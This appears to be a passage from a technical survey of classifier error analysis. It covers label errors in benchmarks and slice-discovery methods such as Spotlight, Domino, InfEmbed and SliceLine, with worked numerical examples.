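Dhara and Sheth took the nearly equal error counts, 118 and 120, to show that the classifier is no more prone to flagging too much than to missing toxic comments. The counts show that it flags about as many comments as are toxic. But it misses 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags only 3% of the others, so toxic comments make up 8% of the data but half of the errors. The paper reports the low detection rate elsewhere, so the problem is how Dhara and Sheth read the matrix.

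*Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people who analyse errors by hand can mistake a feature common to successes and failures for the cause of the failures. Wu and colleagues give an example from BiDAF, a model that answers a question by picking out a span of words from a paragraph. BiDAF isn't strictly a classifier, but the arithmetic is the same. Four of the ten specialists in their user study suspected that BiDAF tends to pick distractors, which are wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong number when a question calls for a number. The errors seem to support this, since 192 of them (5.7%) fit the pattern for names, numbers, dates and similar items.

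However, BiDAF was right on 79% of the questions whose paragraph contained a possible distractor. Its accuracy was 80% on all questions with this type of answer and 68% overall, so questions with distractors are not a failure region. Wu and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 88% when BiDAF's answer was of the right type. That figure is less informative than it looks, because a correct answer always has the right type, so this restriction can exclude only wrong answers.

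### When the label is wrong

When a label is wrong, a classifier that is confident in the right answer gets a high loss, so mislabelled examples tend to collect at the top of a list sorted by loss. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) found this with a popular sentiment classifier and 20,000 Amazon reviews, labelled positive for four or five stars and negative for one or two. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled. In one, a customer called a CD "a waste of money" and thought one star too generous, but the rating was four or five stars.

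The classifier also consistently labelled Spanish reviews negative, a real failure that wasn't apparent from the top of the loss list. d'Eon and colleagues found it with their own algorithm, which searches an embedding for areas of high loss.

On photographs of faces, the highest-loss images were a jumble of covered, blurred and badly lit faces. But on chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy", two patterns were easy to see in the loss list, a letter R at the side of the image and very high contrast. d'Eon and colleagues were not convinced that their algorithm added much on the X-rays. They judged all these lists by eye and gave no counts, so the Amazon result clearly shows a risk but does not measure it.

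As a classifier improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose there are two classes, 1% of the labels are wrong at random, and the classifier is truly wrong on 5% of inputs. The apparent errors are then 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 95%, or 5.9% of the data, and about one in six of them is a label error. If the classifier's true error rate falls to 1%, half of its apparent errors are label errors.

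Test sets often contain this many wrong labels or more. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known data sets and had five online workers check each flagged example. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with 3.9% wrong in a collection of Amazon reviews and about 6% in ImageNet.

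The Amazon figure is probably too high. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, rechecked the same 1,000 flagged reviews with stricter controls against careless workers and confirmed 510 label errors instead of 732, which would lower the estimate to about 2.7%. They also found that ranking reviews by loss, using a few modern language models together, worked better than the flagging algorithm. Among the same number of reviews from the top of this ranking, 66% were mislabelled, compared with 51% of those the algorithm flagged. Ordering by loss is thus one of the better tools for finding bad labels, but a poor one for finding failure regions, because mislabelled examples crowd the top of the list. Deleting the top of the list doesn't solve the problem, because the losses of real label errors overlap a good deal with those of correctly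 labelled examples.

The early estimate for ImageNet was too low. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

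In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used these annotations to check the errors of 66 classifiers. By Guo's slightly different count, 11.1% of all labels were wrong.

| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All images | 11.1% |
| Errors of one ResNet-50 classifier | 28% |
| Lowest average confidence in the label | 58% |
| Errors of all 66 classifiers | 61% |

The last two rows cover about the same number of images, just under 4% of the set. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a correct label, showed objects of a single class and led every classifier to name something that wasn't there. The figures depend on who relabels the images, since an earlier set of corrected labels gives 69% instead of 61%.

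ImageNet is an unusually messy data set, with 1,000 classes that include many similar breeds and species. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Guo counts 0.8% of its test labels as wrong. Even so, about half of the few images that all of the strongest classifiers got wrong were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case). Checking misclassified images by hand seems to reduce the share that are mislabelled. ImageNet-A contains images that a classifier got wrong and that people then screened by hand. One annotator judged 10% of a sample from it to be mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet itself.

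*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in Pascal VOC, a data set for locating objects in photographs, are unmarked objects, many of them small. If a detector finds one of these objects, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

Careful review can separate real mistakes from apparent ones, but it is slow. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet images. To confirm that a plain yellow car in one image was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis. They found that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes. Of the other 378, about 41% were obvious blunders and the rest were subtler, mostly confusions between similar classes. Obvious blunders therefore made up less than a quarter of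 the original list.

Wrong labels can also hide failures. In Guo's data, the typical ImageNet classifier counted as wrong on only 53% of the mislabelled images. On the other 47%, it gave the same wrong answer as the label, perhaps because the training labels contain similar mistakes. These images don't appear on a list of errors, so correcting only the labels of listed errors leaves them counted as successes and makes the accuracy too high. Label checks, like the search for patterns, need to include some inputs that the classifier apparently got right.

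### Tools that count both sides

Wu and colleagues' tool, Errudite, makes it easier to include the correct predictions. The analyst writes a query such as "questions longer than 20 words", and Errudite finds every matching example and shows how many the model got right and wrong. Queries can combine many attributes, including grammatical categories and the overlap between a question and a sentence. The distractor figures came from a series of such queries, each adding one condition.

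Writing a query also forces the analyst to define a group of errors precisely. BiDAF's developers had sorted 50 errors by hand, and one of their groups was answers with imprecise boundaries. Wu and colleagues asked the ten participants to recreate this group with Errudite. Participants rated the accuracy of their versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but the groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. Specialists can disagree this much even over a category that seems simple, so percentages from hand-sorted errors mean little without an exact definition.

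An imprecise boundary is also a kind of mistake and not a kind of input, so this group can't be a failure region.

Errudite can also edit inputs. For each of the 192 distractor errors, Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in the paragraph with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 48% of cases, a different wrong answer in 29%, and the same span, now containing the symbol, in 23%. So distractors may well contribute to individual errors, even though questions with distractors are not especially hard. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because removing a model's first choice makes a different answer likely whatever caused the mistake.

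The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the query. *iSEA* (2022) raises this objection and describes a tool that automatically proposes error-prone groups based on the words in the text. Images are also harder to search because they usually come without searchable attributes. *VibE* (2025) addresses both problems. GPT-4, a large language model, suggests possible causes of error for a group of images, and the analyst can search the whole data set for any suspected cause by describing it in words. The search uses CLIP and returns images whether or not the model classified them correctly, so the analyst can compare performance with and without the suspected cause. Like any search by embedding, it will miss some matching images and return some that don't match.

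*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) automates the reading of errors. A language model examines each incorrect answer from the model under study, identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then merges the labels into broader categories and assigns every error to one. The analysis is no longer limited to 50 or 200 errors, but the size of a category is still only its share of the errors. If 40% of the errors fell under "arithmetic", the model might be bad at arithmetic, or the test might contain a lot of it. To find out, an analyst would have to identify the test questions that require arithmetic and count how many the model got right.

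## Grouping errors into slices

A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a classifier and labelled data and returns groups of inputs on which the classifier seems to do worse, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. For images and text, most of these methods compute an embedding for each input, sometimes compress it to fewer numbers, and then search for areas where errors are concentrated. If similar inputs lie close together, the inputs in such an area should have something in common that a person can recognise. Plumb and colleagues compared six methods, some of which keep all of the embedding's numbers, while others keep 128 or two. Most then search for Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, but one uses a decision tree and another a linear model.

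Ordinary clustering groups inputs by similarity alone, so a cluster may have only an average error rate. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each input's loss to its embedding as an extra number before clustering often fails to find the slices with many errors, probably because a single number hardly affects the distance between embeddings that contain hundreds. The algorithms differ mainly in how they make errors count for more.

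### Spotlight: the area with the highest average loss

Spotlight, the algorithm with which d'Eon and colleagues found the misclassified Spanish reviews, searches for a ball in the embedding space where the average loss is as high as possible. It gives each input a weight:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the input, μ is the centre of the ball, and τ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. Spotlight chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average of the losses ℓᵢ, on condition that the weights add up to at least a minimum size S:

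maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size, the ball would shrink onto the input with the highest loss, which is often a mislabelled one. Suppose that ten images have embeddings on a line:

| Position | Images | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 |

With S = 1, the best ball contains only the image at −10. With S = 3, a ball around −10 must include the easy images at 0 to collect enough weight, which lowers its average loss to 1.6. The best ball now contains the three images at 4, with an average loss of 2.0.

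The search starts with a ball that covers the whole data set and adjusts μ and τ in 5,000 small steps. A penalty keeps the total weight above a minimum, which gradually decreases from the size of the data set to just above S.

To find another region, Spotlight multiplies each loss by 1 − kᵢ/max k and searches again. Inputs near the centre of the last ball then no longer count. In the example, the losses at 4 drop to zero and the next ball centres on −10, with two-thirds of its weight on easy images. Spotlight returns as many regions as the user asks for, so the later ones may be as poor as this.

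The results also depend on S. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest balls were too narrow to show a pattern and the largest were too broad, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. Night scenes make up 2% of the pedestrian data, so the image setting would suit them. If a region were a quarter of that size, most of the ball would have to be other images.

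Spotlight needs the loss for each input. Its published form also needs the activations from the classifier's last hidden layer, so black-box access is not enough.

### What Spotlight found

d'Eon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict perceived gender on FairFace, a collection of 100,000 face photographs with annotations for perceived age, race and gender. Spotlight did not use the age or race annotations. It returned five regions:

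- faces in profile
- mostly young children
- shadowed or partly hidden faces
- Black faces in poor light
- Asian faces

Nobody had annotated profile views or shadows, so a breakdown by the existing annotations would have missed them. For comparison, d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters each class separately. Each of its three worst clusters mixed camera angles, lighting conditions and hidden faces.

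The age and race annotations confirmed that some regions had an unusual mix of people, but this finding does not give an error rate for any group. The region of young children may also reflect how hard it is for anyone to tell a young child's gender from a photograph.

On the Amazon reviews, the patterns were not obvious from reading the highest-weighted examples, so d'Eon and colleagues listed the words that were unusually frequent in each region. For the Spanish reviews the list began "que, est, como, y, las", which made the region easy to identify. They described another region as long-winded reviews of novels, but few people would guess that from its list, which included "super", "wearing", "job" and "bigger". The third region contained reviews that mentioned customer service, such as product returns, and that the classifier rated as extremely negative. GEORGE also put many Spanish reviews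 in one of its worst clusters, so finding the Spanish failure did not require Spotlight's search.

The regions on ImageNet were coherent but less useful. They included tools, dogs, and green plants that often had an animal hiding among them. ImageNet has many classes of dog, so a dog region mainly shows that the classifier confuses breeds, which a confusion matrix would also show.

To avoid cherry-picking, d'Eon and colleagues also included two other tests that gave ambiguous results. One used a model that answers questions about Wikipedia articles. Spotlight gave more weight to questions from the articles on packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss. A list of the highest-loss questions revealed only civil disobedience, so Spotlight found one more topic, but the researchers found little structure beyond these two. It was also unclear which embedding to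 use, because the model computes one for each piece of the text and none for the whole question. They chose the embedding of a marker that stands for the whole text.

The other ambiguous test was on the chest X-rays, where the loss list had already made the two recognisable patterns easy to see. Other regions may have meant something to a radiologist, but none of the researchers had that training. The classifier had also learned from only a few thousand images, which may have given it a poor embedding.

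d'Eon and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary mixture of Gaussian clusters would find areas of equally high loss. On three of four data sets, Spotlight's first region had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher average but contained fewer examples. This is good evidence that the search finds areas of high loss, but not that those areas are coherent.

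### Domino: clusters that share a kind of error

A missed pedestrian and a false alarm can have the same loss, so Spotlight may put both in one region. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses the label and the prediction separately. It assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, a distribution of labels and a distribution of predictions, and within a slice the three are independent. Domino fits these distributions by maximising the log-likelihood:

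Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the inputs and the inner one over the slices. P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ is its label, and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each slice and updating the slices' distributions to match.

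The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose the classifier misses a pedestrian in a night scene, and that there are two slices of equal size:

- In the night slice, half of the images have the label "pedestrian" and half of the predictions are "no pedestrian".
- In the slice of daytime misses, both shares are 90%.

Based on its embedding alone, the image is 1,000 times as likely to come from the night slice as from the slice of daytime misses. The label and prediction favour the daytime slice by 0.9² to 0.5², or 3.24 to 1. With γ = 1, the combined odds still favour the night slice by about 309 to 1. With γ = 10, the factor of 3.24 becomes 3.24¹⁰, or about 127,000, and the odds favour the daytime slice by 127 to 1. A high γ produces slices whose images share a kind of error but may have little else in common, while a low γ produces coherent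 slices that may not contain many errors.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise users to lower it when the slices seem incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does no worse on them than on other data. This advice is sensible, but it means the person interpreting the slices also adjusts the algorithm until the slices look right.

Domino fits 25 slices to the whole data set, including areas where the classifier does well, and returns the slices where the distributions of labels and predictions differ most. These distributions can be identical even when every prediction is wrong, as in a slice made up half of missed pedestrians and half of false alarms. Domino makes such a slice less likely by starting from clusters that each come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix.

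Separating errors by kind also makes it harder to estimate an error rate. A slice of missed pedestrians at night leaves out the night scenes that the classifier got right, and the investigator still has to find those first.

Domino needs only labels, predictions and an embedding from a separate model, so black-box access is enough. Its usual embedding, CLIP, also lets it propose a text description of each slice.

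### PlaneSpot: clusters on a flat map

Clustering is generally easier with fewer dimensions, and Plumb and colleagues took this idea about as far as it goes. Their method, PlaneSpot, works on one class at a time:

1. It takes the classifier's last hidden layer as the embedding of each image.
2. It compresses the embedding to two numbers with scvis, a technique that biologists use to identify types of cell, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1.
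3. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w.
4. It fits Gaussian clusters to these three numbers, using a standard statistical criterion to choose how many.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

The weight w has a similar role to Domino's γ. Plumb and colleagues set it to 0.025, so the largest possible difference in confidence counts as only a fortieth of the map's width. Even so, PlaneSpot found far fewer planted failures with w = 0.

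The ranking is meant to favour clusters that are large and have high error rates. The night scenes would score 0.3 × 60 = 18, while a cluster of three misclassified images would score 3. But a cluster of 8,000 images with the average error rate of 5% contains 400 errors and scores 20, more than the night scenes. Users should therefore compare each cluster's error rate with the overall rate before interpreting its rank.

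Two dimensions let people inspect the map themselves. Plumb and colleagues did this for several large data sets and could see known failures as separate groups of points. Many of the groups were small or oddly shaped, so a standard clustering algorithm would probably have missed them. The team suggests letting people draw the clusters, although nobody had yet systematically compared this with automatic clustering.

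PlaneSpot reads the classifier's internal activations as well as its confidence, so it also requires more than black-box access.

### InfEmbed: errors with the same source

The methods so far treat a slice as coherent if its members look alike to some network. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that errors belong together if the classifier is "wrong for the same reason". They take the reason to be the training data. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if one removed z′ and trained the classifier again:

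I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Two test examples are "wrong for the same reason" if every training example has about the same influence on both.

Listing these influences would take one number per training example. Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, instead computes a short embedding for each example, usually of 100 numbers, so that multiplying two embeddings approximates the influence. It then groups the test examples with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres. A variant keeps splitting groups until it finds slices that meet a rule, such as having at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy.

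If one considers only the classifier's last layer, the similarity between two examples comes down to a product:

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

Here x and x′ are the examples' last-layer activations, y and y′ their labels written as ones and zeros, and p and p′ the predicted probabilities. If the classifier gave a missed pedestrian a pedestrian probability of 0.1, the first factor is 1.44 for a comparison with a pedestrian at 0.2, 0.09 with a pedestrian at 0.95, and −1.62 with a false alarm at 0.9. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate misses from false alarms without a parameter like γ, and also to separate errors from correct predictions.

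That second tendency is clear in its results on news stories. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a classifier that made 475 errors on 7,600 stories. They found nine slices, which together held 452 stories with an accuracy of 3%, and so roughly 440 of the errors. In effect, InfEmbed had sorted the errors by type. One slice consisted of 45 business stories classified as "world", perhaps because they named a country. Another contained technology stories classified as "business", and Wang and colleagues thought many of these were really errors in the dataset's labels.

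On ImageNet, one slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training examples that most increased the loss on this slice all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. This resemblance may well be a shared reason for the errors, but few people would have recognised the slice as coherent without those training examples. The resemblance also gives no simple rule for deciding whether a new photograph belongs to the slice, so the slice does not meet the coherence condition for a failure region.

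InfEmbed needs the classifier's weights, the ability to compute gradients, and at least a sample of the training data. An outside auditor rarely has all of these.

### Manifold compactness: coherence as geometry

Domino and PlaneSpot encourage coherence indirectly, through clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure and maximise it directly in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They assume that real data tend to lie on a curved surface (a manifold) inside the embedding space. Two points on different folds of this surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

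To approximate distances along the surface, they link each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They set qᵢⱼ to 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i, and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is the sum of qᵢⱼ over all ordered pairs in the slice, divided by the number of inputs in it. If a slice has three images and each is linked to the other two, there are six links and the compactness is 2. If the three images have no links, the compactness is 0.

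The search then gives every input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

while keeping the total weight below a chosen share of the data. The inputs with the largest weights form the slice. With λ = 0, this simply selects the top of the loss list. Suppose that three scattered images have a loss of 3 each and three linked ones a loss of 2 each. The scattered images score 9 and the linked ones 6 + 6λ, so the linked images win as soon as λ exceeds 0.5. To find another slice, one removes the first from the data and repeats the search.

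Yu and colleagues tested the measure on photographs of celebrities. They expected coherence to rise when they narrowed a slice, for instance from blond people to blond men. In this case, variance, which measures spread by straight-line distance, rose from 36.2 to 39.6, indicating less coherence. Compactness improved every time they narrowed a slice. The variance figure is not necessarily a mistake, though, because blond men might be a more varied group than blond people in general, who are mostly women in this collection.

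The slices themselves are more convincing. A hair-colour classifier was 76.4% accurate on people with blond hair overall but 33.8% accurate on the slice, and all the images that Yu and colleagues sampled from the slice showed men. They also looked for failures of an object detector on a large collection of driving scenes. Its detection score was 71.4% overall and 53.8% on the slice for pedestrians, and 69.2% overall and 57.3% on the slice for traffic lights. The images sampled from both slices were all taken at night, whereas the highest-loss images had hardly any visible pattern.

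The search selects inputs with a high loss, so these figures do not measure the classifier's failure on blond men or at night in general. Yu and colleagues also use compactness as their main score for coherence when they compare methods, which favours the method that maximises compactness.

The search uses an outside embedding and a loss for each input, so it needs only black-box access, as long as the classifier returns confidence scores. It also applies to tasks other than classification because it works from losses.

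### Whose notion of similarity?

| Method | Source of the embedding | What it reads from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The classifier | Last hidden layer, losses |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier | Last hidden layer, confidence |
| InfEmbed | The classifier | Weights, gradients (and training data) |
| Domino | A separate network | Predictions |
| Manifold compactness | A separate network | Losses |

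How much access to the classifier a method needs depends more on the embedding than on the search. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight on outside embeddings in their comparisons, and used this way, it needs only the classifier's losses. The embedding also determines which inputs count as similar, and therefore which failures a method can find.

These methods can miss failures when they use the classifier's own embedding, as can a search for prototypes. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds that learns to recognise the background instead. Its last layer then mostly represents the background, so both kinds of bird lie close together when photographed over water. Spotlight therefore can't separate the land birds, which the classifier gets wrong, from the water birds, which it gets right.

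A method that also uses labels can avoid this by using them to separate the two kinds of bird. This may be why Eyuboglu and colleagues got better results than the bird example would suggest. They ran Domino's clustering on different embeddings in tests with planted failures. The classifier's own embedding generally did much worse than outside ones, but the gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading feature of the image. Their explanation is that a classifier has to represent any feature it relies on.

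Similarity in an outside embedding depends on how that embedding was trained. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, so it is likely to separate images that people would describe differently, which helps with coherence. But it may not separate images that differ in something captions seldom mention, such as camera height. Yu and colleagues present compactness as needing no extra information, but their neighbour links come from CLIP, so much of that information enters through the embedding.

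CLIP is also a poor choice for data unlike the images it learned from. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues instead trained embeddings on images paired with radiologists' reports. Similarity between these embeddings depends on what radiologists write down, which should include a chest drain but may not include the make of the scanner. Wang and colleagues object that such methods rely on outside networks, and a suitable one may not exist for a new kind of data. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino did better than Spotlight on photographs but worse on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, and traced part of the difference to CLIP.

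The result also depends on whose images and captions were used to train the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on material from the web may reflect social biases, and ask whether methods that use them are less likely to identify failures on underrepresented groups. If an embedding mixes such a group's images with everyone else's, the classifier's errors on them will not form a separate cluster. Investigators with the resources should therefore run the search with more than one embedding.

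### Searching combinations of attributes

Data in a table, with columns such as age and occupation, can be sliced without an embedding. A slice can be defined by a combination of conditions, such as "sex = male and education = doctorate". These conditions describe the slice, which includes every matching row, whether or not the classifier got it right. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) uses such slices instead of clusters because the members of a cluster can differ in many columns, so the user has to work out what they share. In the paper's experiments, ordinary clusters had about the same average loss as the rest of the data.

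Their tool, SliceFinder, compares the average loss in a slice with the average loss in all other rows. It divides the difference by a measure of how much individual losses vary:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(σ² + σ′²)

Here σ² and σ′² are the variances of the losses inside and outside the slice. An effect size of 0.5 means the two averages differ by about half a standard deviation. A slice qualifies if its effect size exceeds a threshold and the difference passes a significance test corrected for the number of slices tested.

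SliceFinder first checks every single condition, then pairs, then triples, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user requested. It does not add conditions to a slice that already qualifies, because Chung and colleagues consider a larger slice with a shorter description more useful. They also tried a decision tree, which divides the rows step by step. But a tree's branches can't overlap, so the tree may miss one of two overlapping slices.

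One test of SliceFinder used a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first slice was married people, with 14,065 of about 30,000 rows and an effect size of 0.58. The second and third were husbands and wives, who together number 13,869, so the first three results are practically one finding. The last two were people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 or 4,386, with fewer than 100 rows each. A slice of nearly half the data is easy to understand but hard to act on. The loss may be higher for married people because high and low incomes are both common among them, which would make their incomes harder to predict.

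Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that the rule against refining can hide the slices with the largest errors. If "married" qualifies, SliceFinder never checks "married and self-employed". SliceLine instead gives every combination a score:

score = α(error rate in the slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1)

Here n is the number of rows and |S| is the number in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that score above zero and meet a minimum size, which by default is 1% of the data or 32 rows, whichever is larger.

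No slice can score above zero at α = 0.5, the default listed in Sagadeeva and Boehm's algorithm. At that value the score equals (s − 1)/(2d), where s is the slice's share of the errors and d is its share of the data, and s can't exceed 1. The night scenes have six times the overall error rate and make up a fiftieth of the data, so their score is 5α − 49(1 − α). This is −22 at α = 0.5 and 2.3 at α = 0.95, and it is positive only when α is above about 0.91.

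The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, but SliceLine can skip most of them. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its number of rows or its total error. If only 90 rows meet a condition and the minimum is 100, SliceLine can discard every combination that includes it. SliceLine also calculates the highest score that any refinement of a slice could reach, and skips the refinements if that score is too low to make the list of top slices. The result is guaranteed to contain the true top slices, whereas SliceFinder's search may stop before reaching them.

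Both tools need only a table of attributes and an error or loss for each row, so black-box access is enough. They also work for images that have suitable annotations. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes applying SliceLine to attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a similar search that adds one attribute at a time and drops combinations with too few images. Such a search can return slices like "men who are mostly hidden", but it can return "night scenes" only if a person or another model has recorded the lighting.

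## Describing a region in words and testing it on new inputs

SliceFinder and SliceLine return conditions such as "married", which anyone can check for a new row of a table. Methods that cluster images return only the images, so someone still has to describe what they have in common. The result is a failure hypothesis, which states where the classifier does worse and can be tested on new data. For example, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, report that Google's Cloud Vision service missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

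With a description such as "snow-covered stop signs", a developer can collect new photographs that fit it and measure how often the detector misses the signs. If it misses them no more often than other stop signs, the hypothesis that it does worse on snow-covered ones was wrong. A cluster without a description is less useful for this test. A program can use the cluster's centre and size to check whether an existing photograph falls inside it, but a developer can't work out from these numbers what to photograph. Domino's clusters are even more limited, because assigning an image to one requires the image's label.

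The exact wording of a description matters. "Stop signs in snow" fits both a sign partly covered by snow and a clean sign beside a snowy road. Suppose a detector misses 50% of the signs that snow partly covers and 5% of all others, and that snow partly covers one in five of the signs photographed in snowy weather. The error rate for "stop signs in snow" is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. The gap is about nine points, so a test with a ten-point threshold would reject the hypothesis even though the failure is real.

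### Picking the nearest phrase

CLIP's shared space for images and text also lets Domino describe its slices in words. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. Collect candidate phrases and compute an embedding for each.
2. Average the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to images that belong to it more clearly.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
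4. Return the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

Subtracting the class average stops Domino from merely repeating the label. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how clearly an image shows a pedestrian and one for how dark it is. Missed pedestrians at night average (0.8, 0.5), and all pedestrian images average (0.8, 0.1). The embedding of "a photo of a pedestrian" is (1, 0), and that of "a photo of night" is (0, 1). Without the subtraction, the pedestrian phrase scores 0.8 and the night phrase 0.5, so Domino would choose the pedestrian phrase. With it, the slice's average becomes (0, 0.4), and the night phrase scores higher, at 0.4 to 0.

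Domino can only return a phrase from its list of candidates. For photographs of celebrities, a language model filled in the blanks in thirty templates to produce 10,000 phrases. For ImageNet, the researchers put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of [blank]", so a description could name snow or a sign, but not a sign covered by snow. For chest X-rays, the candidates were about 160,000 texts from physicians' reports.

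In tests on photographs where the researchers knew the right answer, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. The name was in the top ten in 49% to 57% of cases. These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but a user who doesn't know the answer also has to rule out the other nine phrases in the top ten.

Domino returns the nearest phrase even if the images have nothing in common. Gao and colleagues applied it to two ImageNet classifiers and six classes, including bananas and brooms. When the phrases came from templates, 62% of the descriptions were nonsensical or didn't mention the class, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". When a captioning network wrote the descriptions instead, 33% were.

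A sensible description can also be wrong about the failure. One slice had the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the classifier got only 10% of new images fitting that caption wrong. The woman and the chair may have appeared in the few misclassified pictures by coincidence.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) guards against this in chest X-rays by comparing the errors in a slice with correctly classified images of the same class. The framework runs Domino's clustering on embeddings that can combine the image, the radiologist's report and metadata such as the angle of the picture. It then scores each word in the reports and metadata by TF-IDF, which rises with how often a word occurs in a text and falls with how many texts contain it. The description consists of the words whose average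 score is much higher among the errors. Finally, the framework checks whether each word's embedding is closer to the misclassified images than to the correct ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the framework on planted failures, which researchers build into a classifier to see whether a method finds them. One classifier did worse on collapsed lungs with tubes and other supporting devices, and another on enlarged hearts seen from the side. A third learned from frontal X-rays with many wrong labels. The table gives the average precision at ten, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted region.

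| Embedding made from | Supporting devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No clustering (all errors) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on side views, which is unsurprising because the metadata record the view. In the other two tests, the slices were only a little purer than a plain list of errors, and sometimes less pure. These figures are optimistic because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices in each run, and a user could not know which slice was best.

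The words were more useful than the scores suggest. "Tube" and "line" came up for the supporting devices, and "lateral" for the side views. The word for the frontal X-rays was "portable", because portable machines take frontal images. A radiologist might make that connection, but an engineer might test only X-rays from portable machines and never learn that the failure extends to frontal X-rays from fixed ones.

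### Hypotheses from a language model

A language model can combine clues from many texts into one hypothesis. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use GPT-4o for this. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. It translates the classifier's internal activations into an embedding space shared by images and text.
2. It subtracts the average for misclassified images from the average for correctly classified ones.
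3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the difference from a collection of captions or radiology reports.
4. GPT-4o proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, working from the sentences without seeing any images. For each attribute, it also writes sentences for a test.
5. The method compares every image of the class with these test sentences. Images with low similarity form the group that supposedly lacks the attribute, and this group counts as an error slice if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the class.

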